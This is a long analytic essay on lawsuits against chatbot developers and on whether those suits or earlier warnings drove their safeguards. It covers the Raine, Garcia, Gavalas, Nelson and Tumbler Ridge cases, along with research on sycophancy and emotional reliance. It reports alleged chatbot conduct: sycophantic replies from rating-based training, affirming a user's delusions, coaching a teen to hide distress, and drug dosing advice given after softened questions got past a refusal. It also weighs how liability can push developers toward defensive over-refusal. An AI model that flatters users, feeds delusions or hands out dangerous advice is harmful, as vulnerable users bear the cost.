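| Florida State University suits, federal court in Florida | Survivors and victims' families | ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman | OpenAI sought dismissal of amended suits in November 2026 |
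| Nine state lawsuits | Florida in June 2026, eight other states on 14 October | False claims of safety; risks to children | Separate cases in nine state courts |

JCCP 5431 is a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, which brings related California cases before one judge. Coordination spares the parties from arguing the same points in every case. It also makes the first rulings more important to OpenAI, because an early ruling could affect dozens of plaintiffs, and a loss on GPT-4o's design could strengthen many claims at once.

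Adams's estate is part of the coordinated proceedings, and OpenAI wanted the federal court to wait for them. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He observed that failure to warn depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the specific risk (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). A warning about suicide would therefore not necessarily cover violence against others. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

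On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia. If she grants it, a Canadian court would apply its own law and might never rule on the First Amendment question. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the amended Florida State suits.

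The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia coordinated their suits against OpenAI and share the same lawyers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite suicide, violence, delusions and medical advice, but also bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

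*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the states' claims as consumer-law claims about how OpenAI designed and marketed ChatGPT. The states therefore may not have to prove what caused any particular death. They could instead point to the gap between the company's assurances and its product. This makes many more contexts legally risky than those in which someone has died. It also gives OpenAI a reason to check its public statements as carefully as its models. The states object even to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

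Two legal developments involving social media companies have encouraged these claims. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman for harm to her mental health from using Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, an opinion piece, argues that the verdict, if it survives appeal, establishes psychological harm from addictive design as a personal injury. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have made the states more eager to pursue other technology companies.

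Neither outcome decides the chatbot cases. The jury heard about features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, which a court can examine without deciding whether anyone's words were harmful. Chatbot plaintiffs can apply the addictive-design argument most directly to reminders, memory and constant availability. It helps them less when their case depends on what the chatbot wrote.

### How a lawsuit changes conduct before a verdict

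**Publicity** is the form of pressure with the best evidence, because Character.AI and OpenAI each announced changes on the day a family sued, though both had probably begun some of the work earlier.

**Disclosure of documents.** OpenAI has resisted disclosure, which suggests that it expects disclosure to damage it, but there is little sign yet that released documents have changed ChatGPT. British Columbia and the school district said that sealing Van Rootselaar's full account history would hide more than 29,000 messages. OpenAI argued that releasing the material could harm a police investigation, and cited Canadian privacy law and a US law on stored communications. Judge Corley rejected all three arguments, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the press had already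 published many of the exchanges, CityNews reports.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Meta's chatbot guidelines show how much pressure an internal document can put on a developer, but Reuters obtained them without a lawsuit.

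**Expected damages.** The $6 million verdict equals about 52 minutes of profit for Meta, which averaged roughly $165 million a day in 2025, according to The Nation. A thousand similar awards would equal 36 days of profit, which is one reason companies take a first loss seriously. A small company can absorb fewer losses. Character.AI cited legal pressure among its reasons for filing for bankruptcy, although it had earlier financial problems. No developer has publicly attributed a particular safeguard to a forecast of damages, so the influence of expected damages on safeguards is plausible but undocumented.

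**Settlement terms.** A settlement can require a company to change its product, but Character.AI and Google have not disclosed the terms of their settlements with the families. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors before the settlements, so they cannot have caused the ban. There is therefore no public evidence that a settlement has changed how a chatbot handles a conversation.

The clearest example of a court order concerns one user, the alleged stalker whose former girlfriend sued OpenAI anonymously in April 2026. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented it from restoring his access. Her lawyer said the judge had done in less than a business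 day what OpenAI had refused to do for months.

Other plaintiffs want orders that would also affect other users. Soelberg's estate seeks additional safety measures in ChatGPT's design. The parents of Mathias Habib want children's access restricted until an independent party verifies that the product is safe, according to LBCI. That would be a level 6 measure on the scale of commitment, and it would restrict millions of children who have not been harmed. A judge would need strong evidence to impose it before a trial.

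### How the incidents entered law

Lawsuits also gave politicians information they could use. Garcia attached filings from her case to her US Senate testimony in September 2025, and Adam Raine's father testified at the same hearing. That month the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about Adam's death and ChatGPT's safeguards. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* presents these events as early effects of the Raine suit. The center advised the family's lawyers, so it had an interest in showing the suit's influence, but the attorneys general did refer to Adam's case.

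In the same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information on how they measured, tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. One commissioner, Mark Meador, began his statement on the orders with Adam's story. The orders did not require any company to add a safeguard. But a company with no test for emotional dependence in teenagers would have to admit that to the agency, which gives it a reason to create such a test.

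Legislatures went further by requiring specific safeguards. In May 2025, before the Raines sued, New York enacted rules for AI companions, which took effect that November. Operators must have a way to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users at regular intervals that they are not talking to a person.

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Garcia had campaigned for it. As enacted, it requires operators to:

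- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material;
- report each year, from July 2027, on crisis referrals and on their protocols for suicidal thoughts.

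People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They avoid some of the uncertainty in product law because they can point to a specific duty. But the duties are modest. A protocol that relied on keywords could miss messages like Sewell's last ones, and a break every three hours would do little about a dependence that develops over months.

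### Does liability reward defensive replies or ignorance?

One objection to this pressure is that companies will protect themselves instead of their users. The easiest way to do that is to give the chatbot a script. A developer can count how many times its chatbot gave a crisis number, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case, and a refusal is much easier to defend in court than a thoughtful conversation. Developers also have more legal reason to avoid harmful replies than to avoid refusing too often, because a family can sue over a harmful reply, while someone whom a chatbot turned away will rarely have a case.

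OpenAI reportedly banned discussing suicide with minors after the Raine suit, which is some evidence of this effect. The company's partial retreat a month later suggests that the ban was too broad and that other pressures, such as user complaints, can limit defensive behaviour.

Scripted referrals are a weaker defence than they appear because, in a lawsuit over a chatbot's design, the plaintiff can show a jury the whole conversation, including everything between the referrals. A developer that wants to reduce its legal risk therefore has some reason to improve the rest of the conversation, though a court has yet to test this in the Raine case.

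The more serious objection is that liability discourages companies from looking for harm. Garcia accused Google of aiding Character.AI's wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge. The judge let it proceed partly because Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its chatbot technology. By that reasoning, a company that had never done the research would have been safer. Tumbler Ridge raises a similar problem, because employees who read a user's messages create evidence that the company knew.

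For most claims, however, ignorance is a poor defence. A strict-liability design claim does not require proof that the company knew of the risk, and negligence and failure-to-warn claims also cover risks it should have recognised. After so many publicised deaths, no large developer could plausibly claim not to know that teenagers discuss suicide with chatbots. Research can also help a defendant that acted on the findings. Goldman points out that Google had not yet been able to present evidence that it or Character.AI had fixed the problems its employees found.

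Developers have not visibly stopped looking for risks. OpenAI added tests for mental health and emotional reliance after the Raines sued. But outsiders cannot see research that a company decided not to begin, and the incentive to avoid such research is probably strongest for risks that have not yet made the news, because it is easier to claim that nobody could have known about them.

Rules that require testing would reduce this incentive, because a company could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look for problems. California's reporting requirement partly reduces it. But the law's extra protections for children apply only when an operator *knows* that a user is a minor, so an operator that never estimates its users' ages has fewer duties than one that does.

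## Were the dangers known before they became public?

OpenAI had described the risk of emotional reliance in print a year before the Raines sued in August 2025, so it could hardly have claimed not to know about it. Warnings like this one complicate the simplest account, in which companies learned about each danger from the headlines.

A public incident can reveal a danger that nobody at the company had noticed, give a known danger a higher priority, or bring forward work that the company had already planned. Each should leave different evidence. If the danger was new to the company, its older papers, tests and internal messages should not mention it. If the danger was known but rose in priority, those records should mention it, but the company should have assigned staff, money and the power to stop a launch only after the incident. If the incident brought work forward, an older plan should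 show a later date for that work. Company roadmaps and budgets would settle most cases, but few have become public, so outsiders mostly have to compare publication dates.

### The warnings on record

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for more than two years before the faulty GPT-4o update. In December 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In October 2023 Sharma and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which documented sycophancy in five leading assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4. They traced part of it to human ratings, because people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one.

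Eighteen months later, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training reward, and the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI could not have predicted from the research how bad this update would be, but the research had described the mechanism, and both groups had published test questions that a developer could have used. The April 2025 incident therefore exposed a gap in OpenAI's review process more than a new danger. In its May account, OpenAI wrote that for subtle problems such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems", although it had refused to wait for real-world evidence on biological weapons.

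OpenAI itself warned about emotional reliance in its *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024. Some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that friendship with a chatbot might help lonely people while reducing their need for human company. It also noted that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI now criticize this memory feature. OpenAI put the passage in a discussion of effects on society and promised further study, but it did not promise a test that a model had to pass.

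Some of that research appeared on 21 March 2025, five weeks before the update. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, summarises two studies. The research paper is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

In the first study, researchers used software to search nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for signs of empathy, affection or support, and surveyed some users. The vast majority of conversations had no such signs. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group talked to it emotionally much of the time, and these users were more likely to consider it a friend.

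In the second study, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke, how engaging the voice was, and the kind of conversation. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to fare worse, as did those who became attached easily in relationships, though the researchers could not say that either factor caused the harm. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially with heavy use. A developer that looks for danger by topic could therefore miss some users at risk, since someone who uses a chatbot all day for ordinary tasks may also come to depend on it.

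Both studies excluded people who said they were under 18, so they provided little evidence about teenagers. They were also poorly suited to finding rare, severe harm. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of heightened attachment, as OpenAI later estimated for a given week, a random group of 1,000 would include one or two of them. The researchers noted that averages across the platform could hide effects on a small group.

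OpenAI said it had done this work "to stay ahead of emerging challenges". Six weeks later it admitted that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

Early warnings about companion chatbots came from users and a regulator. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who, in about 2022, worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. Other users described guilt and shame at "abandoning" theirs. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of age checks. Character.AI kept its 12+ rating for more than a year after that order.

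### Work under way before the Raine suit

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's addendum of that October, the company said in the GPT-5 system card that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The Raines sued 19 days after the launch, so their suit cannot have prompted that work. The statement is also better evidence than a later one would be, because OpenAI could not have written it in response to the suit.

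In a post published on the day of the suit, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o, so it must already have had some way of counting them. It was already working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, and the October update for people in distress came out only 38 days after the suit.

This evidence suggests that the Raine suit changed the timing and priority of work on a danger OpenAI already knew about. It does not show that OpenAI acted before any public harm. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before GPT-5 came out, and the sycophancy rollback had already led OpenAI to promise more safety work on personal advice. The benchmark work predates the Raine suit, but it may have been a reaction to either of these earlier events.

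### How long the gaps were

The table gives each interval in calendar months, measured from a public case that put pressure on the developer. The warnings are early ones on the public record, and a company may have had older ones it never published.

| Context and developer | Early warning | Public case | Rule or test | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, OpenAI | December 2022: research paper (28 months before) | April 2025: viral replies | August 2025: published test results (4 months after); a written rule already existed | April 2025: rollback (same month) |
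| Emotional reliance, OpenAI | August 2024: GPT-4o system card (12 months before) | August 2025: Raine suit | October 2025: baseline test (2 months after) | None announced for this reason |
| Teenagers with companion chatbots, Character.AI | February 2023: Italian order against Replika (20 months before) | October 2024: Garcia's suit | October 2024: new limits for minors (same month) | November 2025: end of open-ended chat (13 months after) |
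| Threats to others, OpenAI | June 2025: employees debate an account (8 months before) | February 2026: Tumbler Ridge | Referral rule in force by June 2025 (at least 8 months before) | June 2025: account ban (8 months before) |

Counting from the warning instead, OpenAI took 32 months to publish a sycophancy test and 14 to add a standard test of emotional reliance, while Character.AI took 33 months to end open-ended chat for minors. These figures leave out Character.AI's change of age rating in mid-2024, which was easy to evade.

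In these cases, the warning came at least a year before the public case, and the test or effective restriction came after the public case. That timing fits developers changing their priorities better than it fits them discovering a new danger. Violence is different because OpenAI had a rule, reviewers and a ban in place before the shooting. In February 2026, the public learned how OpenAI had applied its rule. A Texas family had already raised the general danger in December 2024, when it alleged that a Character.AI chatbot condoned killing parents.

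The intervals depend heavily on which case counts as the public one. If Garcia's suit counts as the public case for emotional reliance, OpenAI's system card preceded it by only two months, and the test followed a year later. If the Belgian death counts, the harm became public 17 months before OpenAI described the risk, although the warning was still early for ChatGPT itself.

The table is also unfair to developers in one respect, because it includes only warnings that harm later seemed to confirm. Suppose a company's researchers raise 40 risks and four of them lead to serious harm. In hindsight, all four harms had a warning, but at the time each warning had only a one in ten chance of coming true. No company can build a test that can block a launch for every risk its staff mention. This defence is weaker for emotional reliance, because OpenAI had chosen it as one of a few case studies of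 GPT-4o's effects on society and had seen signs of attachment among its own testers.

### Google and the Gemini suits

Google faced its first death suit over its own chatbot, Gemini, after OpenAI and Character.AI had made most of their changes. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, and his father sued on 4 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. The complaint covers the last seven weeks of his life.

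*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the family's allegations. Gavalas allegedly talked to Gemini's synthetic voice as though it were his wife, and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September he allegedly went there armed, looking for a robot and a truck that never came. The family says Gemini had guided him towards staging a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. He killed himself a few days later. CBS News adds that when he told Gemini he was afraid of dying, it allegedly presented death as a way for them to be together.

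Google expressed sympathy and said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It added that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents the Raines, said Gavalas had turned to Gemini for comfort while going through a divorce. Edelson did not know whether Google's human reviewers had seen the most alarming conversations.

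Google announced changes on 7 April, 34 days after the suit. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a redesigned help panel and a one-touch option to call, text or chat with a crisis line. The option stays available for the rest of the conversation. Google also promised crisis lines $30 million over three years. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* notes that the user can dismiss the panel and that Google did not mention the lawsuit.

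The suit came before the changes, but that is weak evidence that it caused them. Google was redesigning a panel it already had, and it says it worked with clinical experts, which would have been hard to do in 34 days. Google's silence about the suit proves little, as was true of Character.AI's. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, a volunteer-style reference page, the donation was unrelated to the case.

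The content of the changes is more informative. Gavalas had allegedly lost touch with reality, and Google says Gemini had referred him to a hotline several times. Making a hotline easier to reach would help someone who wanted to use it, but it addresses the part of the system that Google says had worked. Training Gemini not to confirm false beliefs is much closer to the family's complaint. Jones Bell and Richardson say Google has already done this but do not say when, so the training may have come before or after the suit. They do not mention human review, which Edelson had said was missing.

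They also say protections for children were already in place, including measures to keep Gemini from acting as a companion or encouraging emotional dependence. Another family has since challenged how well Google protected children that winter. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued on 2 November 2026 over her use of Google's AI on a school laptop (The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026)).

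The girl, whom court papers call Emma, began by asking about schoolwork in the autumn of 2025. By December she was writing about anxiety and depression, and early in 2026 about suicide, according to NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). Her school had blocked the Gemini app, but she could reach the same technology through AI Mode in Google Search. Her parents allege that it coached her to hide her distress. They learned of the danger in time, after the school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written, though it had allegedly not flagged the chats.

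Google told reporters that it had shown hotline information in Search for years and had built the same protections into its AI features, according to The Straits Times' *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts*. The parents claim that Google knew the model was unsafe. They cite KORA, an independent research group, which found that the model handled teenagers' mental health crises appropriately only 7 per cent of the time. That finding supports their claim only if Google had seen it, or something like it, before Emma's conversations that winter.

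Around the time of the suit, Google said it would turn Gemini off by default for students' school accounts. The two events were too close together for their timing to show which prompted the other. NDTV reports that schools that keep Google Search would still have to accept some AI features, so the restriction might not have blocked the route Emma used.

### Companies that no family had sued

If lawsuits were the main reason for new safeguards, companies that had not been sued should have acted later or done less. In *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) named OpenAI, Google and Character.AI as AI companies that faced suits over harm to chatbot users in March 2026.

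| Developer | Suit over harm to a chatbot user | Protections and their dates |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024 | Crisis pop-up on the day of the suit; end of open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Distress benchmarks announced 19 days before the suit; parental alerts announced a week after it |
| Google | October 2024 as co-defendant; March 2026 over Gemini | New crisis interface in April 2026; protections for minors already in place |
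| Meta | Not on Harrison Dupré's list | Parental controls announced in October 2025, after a leak |
| Anthropic | Not on Harrison Dupré's list | Sycophancy tests published in December 2022; suicide and self-harm results published by late 2025 |
| Chai | Not on Harrison Dupré's list | Crisis text in 2023, after the Belgian death; no referrals to help when eSafety checked in 2025 |

Anthropic's early research shows that a company can start testing for sycophancy without a lawsuit or public scandal, although publishing a test does not mean that failing it would block a launch. At Chai, by contrast, even a widely reported death did not lead to lasting protection. Meta acted after journalists obtained its guidelines, so publicity without a lawsuit can also be enough to make a company act.

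Harrison Dupré notes that OpenAI and Character.AI made changes after they were sued, including parental controls at both companies and a panel of health experts at OpenAI. But OpenAI's post on the day of the Raine suit said that it was already convening an advisory group of experts, so work on that change had begun inside the company before the lawsuit, although it became public afterward.

Six companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in ways that affect both lawsuits and safeguards. ChatGPT's huge audience probably included more users in crisis than a smaller service's did, which made more lawsuits likely. It also gave OpenAI more reason to build safeguards, even without lawsuits. Character.AI attracted teenagers looking for companionship, while many people use Claude for work. The dates are also when companies announced their safeguards, and a company that publicized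 less may have introduced the same ones earlier.

Companies that have not been sued can also learn from lawsuits against their rivals. Suppose that, without any lawsuits, every developer would take 24 months to add a certain safeguard. A suit against one developer cuts its time to 6 months and prompts its rivals to act within 12. Comparing the defendant with its rivals would suggest that the suit saved 6 months, when it saved 18 for the defendant and 12 for the rivals. The Federal Trade Commission's orders and California's law added to this problem because they also put pressure on companies that no family had sued.

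The California proceedings might produce better evidence. An OpenAI plan written before August 2025 that included a launch date for parental alerts would show how much the Raine suit changed that date.

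## Which harms does waiting for public cases miss or exaggerate?

A company's internal plans could show how fast it reacted to a public case, but not which harms it overlooked because no case became public. A harm linked to a chatbot usually becomes public only after someone suspects the chatbot, the chat logs survive where that person can read them, and a reporter or lawyer takes up the story. Many harms never become public, and some kinds are missed far more often than others.

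### How harms drop out

The expected number of public cases is the number of harms, times the share that someone traces to a chatbot, times the share of those that a reporter or lawyer publicises. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of harm | Harms in a year | Share traced | Share of those publicised | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and sudden, with a revealing chat log | 50 | 1 in 2 | 40% | 10 |
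| Milder, such as a bad diet or a lost tax refund | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Severe but slow, such as a worsening illness | 500 | 1 in 50 | 40% | 4 |

A developer that learned only from public cases would see four times as many sudden, severe harms as milder ones, although milder harms are 1,000 times as common. It would also underestimate slow, severe harms, which are ten times as common as sudden, severe ones but produce fewer than half as many public cases.

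The last step depends on a few people. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's courts before adding four more on 14 October 2026. Lawyers have good reason to prefer clients with complete logs and a clear story, so the best-known cases probably look more clear-cut than the harms they represent.

Even for suicide, the public cases are a tiny sample. OpenAI estimates that a million or more ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and a few dozen lawsuits are not enough to establish how the chatbot usually responds to them.

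### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died at home in San Jose, California, on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. The toxicology report explained his death without mentioning a chatbot. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, knew he used ChatGPT but not how much he relied on it for advice about drugs.

SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) recounts that Turner-Scott came across one of the conversations while looking on Sam's computer for his friends' contact details. Turner-Scott, a lawyer, spent more than 40 hours reading the logs. SFGATE published the story seven months after Sam's death, and she said at the time that she did not have the energy to sue. She and Sam's stepfather, Angus Scott, sued four months later.

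In November 2023, ChatGPT refused to answer a question about kratom and told Sam to ask a health professional. He replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, then closed the tab. Over the next 18 months, it began to answer such questions, sometimes after he softened one it had just rejected. Two weeks before Sam died, a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that Sam had taken a huge amount of Xanax. ChatGPT called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. But over the next ten hours it also gave advice on using the drug, and when Sam asked not to hear about the dangers, it reassured him that his symptoms were normal.

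The accounts of his last night differ. His parents allege that he followed the "exact medical advice GPT-4o had provided and approved" (Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*). One of their lawyers says that ChatGPT did not give even a basic warning that the mixture could be fatal (Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*). In September 2026, Turner-Scott told a hearing organised by Democratic members of Congress that ChatGPT had called kratom and Xanax safe to mix (NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen*).

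The log that SFGATE describes is less one-sided. ChatGPT warned Sam that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol, but he had been drinking. It also suggested an amount of Xanax and offered further help if he still felt sick. Even with the warning, this was not good advice. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist, told SFGATE he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom. A warning followed by an amount could also lead a reader to think the amount is safe.

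OpenAI told SFGATE that it designs its models to provide factual information, handle harmful requests safely and encourage people to seek real-world support. After the lawsuit, a spokesman added that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", CNA reports. OpenAI has pointed out that the version Sam used is no longer available, but it was available when he died, and OpenAI offered GPT-4o in some form for most of the next eight months. By September 2026 no court had decided whether the allegations were true, according to Asianet Newsable's *'ChatGPT Said It Was Safe'*.

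OpenAI already classed health questions as high-stakes in the spring of 2025 and tested its models' answers. SFGATE reports that in the company's own tests, the version Sam used scored 32 per cent on realistic health conversations and 0 per cent on hard ones. These scores appear to come from HealthBench, which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes as 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The 32 per cent means the replies earned about a third of the available marks, not that two-thirds of them were dangerous. SFGATE doesn't date the test, so OpenAI may not have had the scores before Sam died.

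If the allegations are true, the high-stakes label did not protect Sam. Separate test conversations could not show how a model would treat someone it had been advising for 18 months. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that Sam had a "severe" substance use disorder, according to the complaint as summarised in PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son* (2026). His parents allege that ChatGPT used this information to personalise its drug advice when it should have become more careful.

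### Contexts with evidence of harm but few cases

People with an eating disorder may see strict dieting as progress, so they may not complain about a chatbot that helps them do it. Their relatives may attribute the harm to an illness that began long before the person used the chatbot.

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from an eating disorder forum to three freely available models. They asked each question alone and with 16 invented user profiles that varied in race, gender and body size. About 70 per cent of the profiles also contained an explicit sign of an eating disorder. High-risk replies were about twice as common when a question had no profile, although many of the questions contained slang or worries that hinted at the illness. An explicit sign in the profile raised the models' safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

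An automated grader rated each reply on seven kinds of risk, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. Fixing one serious fault, which moves a category from high risk to low, adds 2 of the 14 possible points, or 14 per cent. The typical gain was about that large. A reply with one high-risk fault and no others still scores 86 per cent, which could make a dangerous answer look fairly safe.

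The models protected some users better than others, and body size made the largest difference. Wang and colleagues think the pattern reflects a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. If families and doctors share that stereotype, they would be less likely to recognise the illness in anyone else, so public cases could strengthen it.

*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 11,712 constructed prompts, each combining something about the user with a request. Up to about 30 per cent of replies were unsafe for neutral requests, and 68.2 per cent in risky contexts. None of the models consistently refused when clinicians would have considered any advice unsafe. The models were small ones from 2024, so the rates may not apply to ChatGPT, and the clinician who reviewed 268 replies was a co-author. The two studies show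 that harm is plausible, but neither counts people who were harmed.

A topic can still gain attention without a widely publicized death. Pucci and colleagues note that the press reported on pro-anorexia characters on Character.AI in 2024, and OpenAI included disordered eating in its rules for teenagers in 2025.

OpenAI has said that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to CNA. If its replies harmed one in a million of them, a rate invented for illustration, 40 people would be harmed each day. The known lawsuits are far fewer. They include those over Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan, and one by a man who blames ChatGPT's treatment advice for a mental health crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026)).

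The Nelson complaint cites a test that used 60 medical scenarios written by clinicians to produce 960 replies. According to PPC Land's summary, OpenAI's system missed high-risk emergencies in more than half of the acute cases. The plaintiffs chose this study to support their case, but it measures missed emergencies, which lawsuits rarely reveal. When a patient stays at home because a chatbot was reassuring, relatives may think the patient simply waited too long.

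**Financial advice.** Someone who follows bad tax advice may not find out until a penalty notice arrives a year later, and the loss will rarely justify hiring a lawyer. State governments can sue over many small losses at once, which may be why the attorneys general included tax advice in their suits. Their allegations do not establish how often ChatGPT gets taxes wrong.

Waiting for public cases may miss harms to older people and to people who use chatbots in languages other than English. Almost all the known suits are in American courts. The family of Mathias Habib, from Lebanon, sued in San Francisco with the help of an American legal group, which most families abroad would struggle to find. There is also some evidence that models give foreign users worse answers. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models answered factual questions less accurately when a profile described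 the user as having weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. The experiment did not measure safety, and its questions were not about a crisis.

Older people use chatbots less for some purposes, which partly explains why few of the known cases involve them. In a 2026 poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation, Americans aged 18 to 29 used AI for mental health information at about three times the rate of those aged 50 and over. But a chatbot's role in harm to older people is probably also harder to trace. When an 80-year-old dies after a mistake with medicines, relatives have less reason to look for an unusual cause than parents do when a healthy teenager dies.

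**Slow effects on judgement and relationships.** The state suits also allege harm to critical thinking, but no single chat log could prove that. If chatbot use raised the share of lonely people from 20 to 21 per cent, there would be 8 million more lonely people among 800 million users, and none of them could show that the chatbot was responsible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 50,000 people, split evenly between two groups. That is roughly 50 times as many as took part in OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT.

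### What incident databases record

Researchers and officials often use incident databases to see which harms are common. Two of these databases cover Sam Nelson's death, and their entries differ in ways that would affect a count.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* (2026) dates the incident to 31 May 2025, the day he died. An editor created the entry 40 days after SFGATE's story, and it is based on four press reports. Software assigned it to the category "exposure to toxic content", so anyone counting cases of dangerous medical advice, or of people relying too much on a chatbot, could easily miss it.

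The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026) is dated to the lawsuit, nearly a year later. Its machine-generated summary reports an allegation that ChatGPT advised Sam to combine Xanax, kratom and alcohol. In the log SFGATE read, ChatGPT told him not to take Xanax if he had been drinking. As with the Belgian death, the OECD's summary makes the chatbot's role sound simpler than the news reporting does.

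The databases' own descriptions of how they collect incidents show a reporting bias. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news sources. The AI Incident Database requires a report from outside the database for each new incident. The only exceptions are "variants", events with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, which the database groups under that incident. If 1,000 people received the same bad medical advice from one chatbot, they might therefore appear as one incident, or as none if no newspaper had covered the first case.

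The number of reports per incident is a poor guide to how serious a context is. The database's entry on the Tumbler Ridge shooting has 42 reports, including The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026), while the entry on Sam's death has four. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, so the coverage per victim was similar, at about five reports each compared with four for Sam. Report counts are more misleading for comparing deaths, which can attract several reports each, with the many harms that attract none.

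### The costs of too much caution

A developer that reacts strongly to a public case may also do harm by refusing or redirecting people who needed an answer. Sam's parents want a court to order hard-coded refusals for questions about illicit drugs and an automatic end to conversations during a medical crisis, according to PPC Land. His logs contain some evidence for and against both measures.

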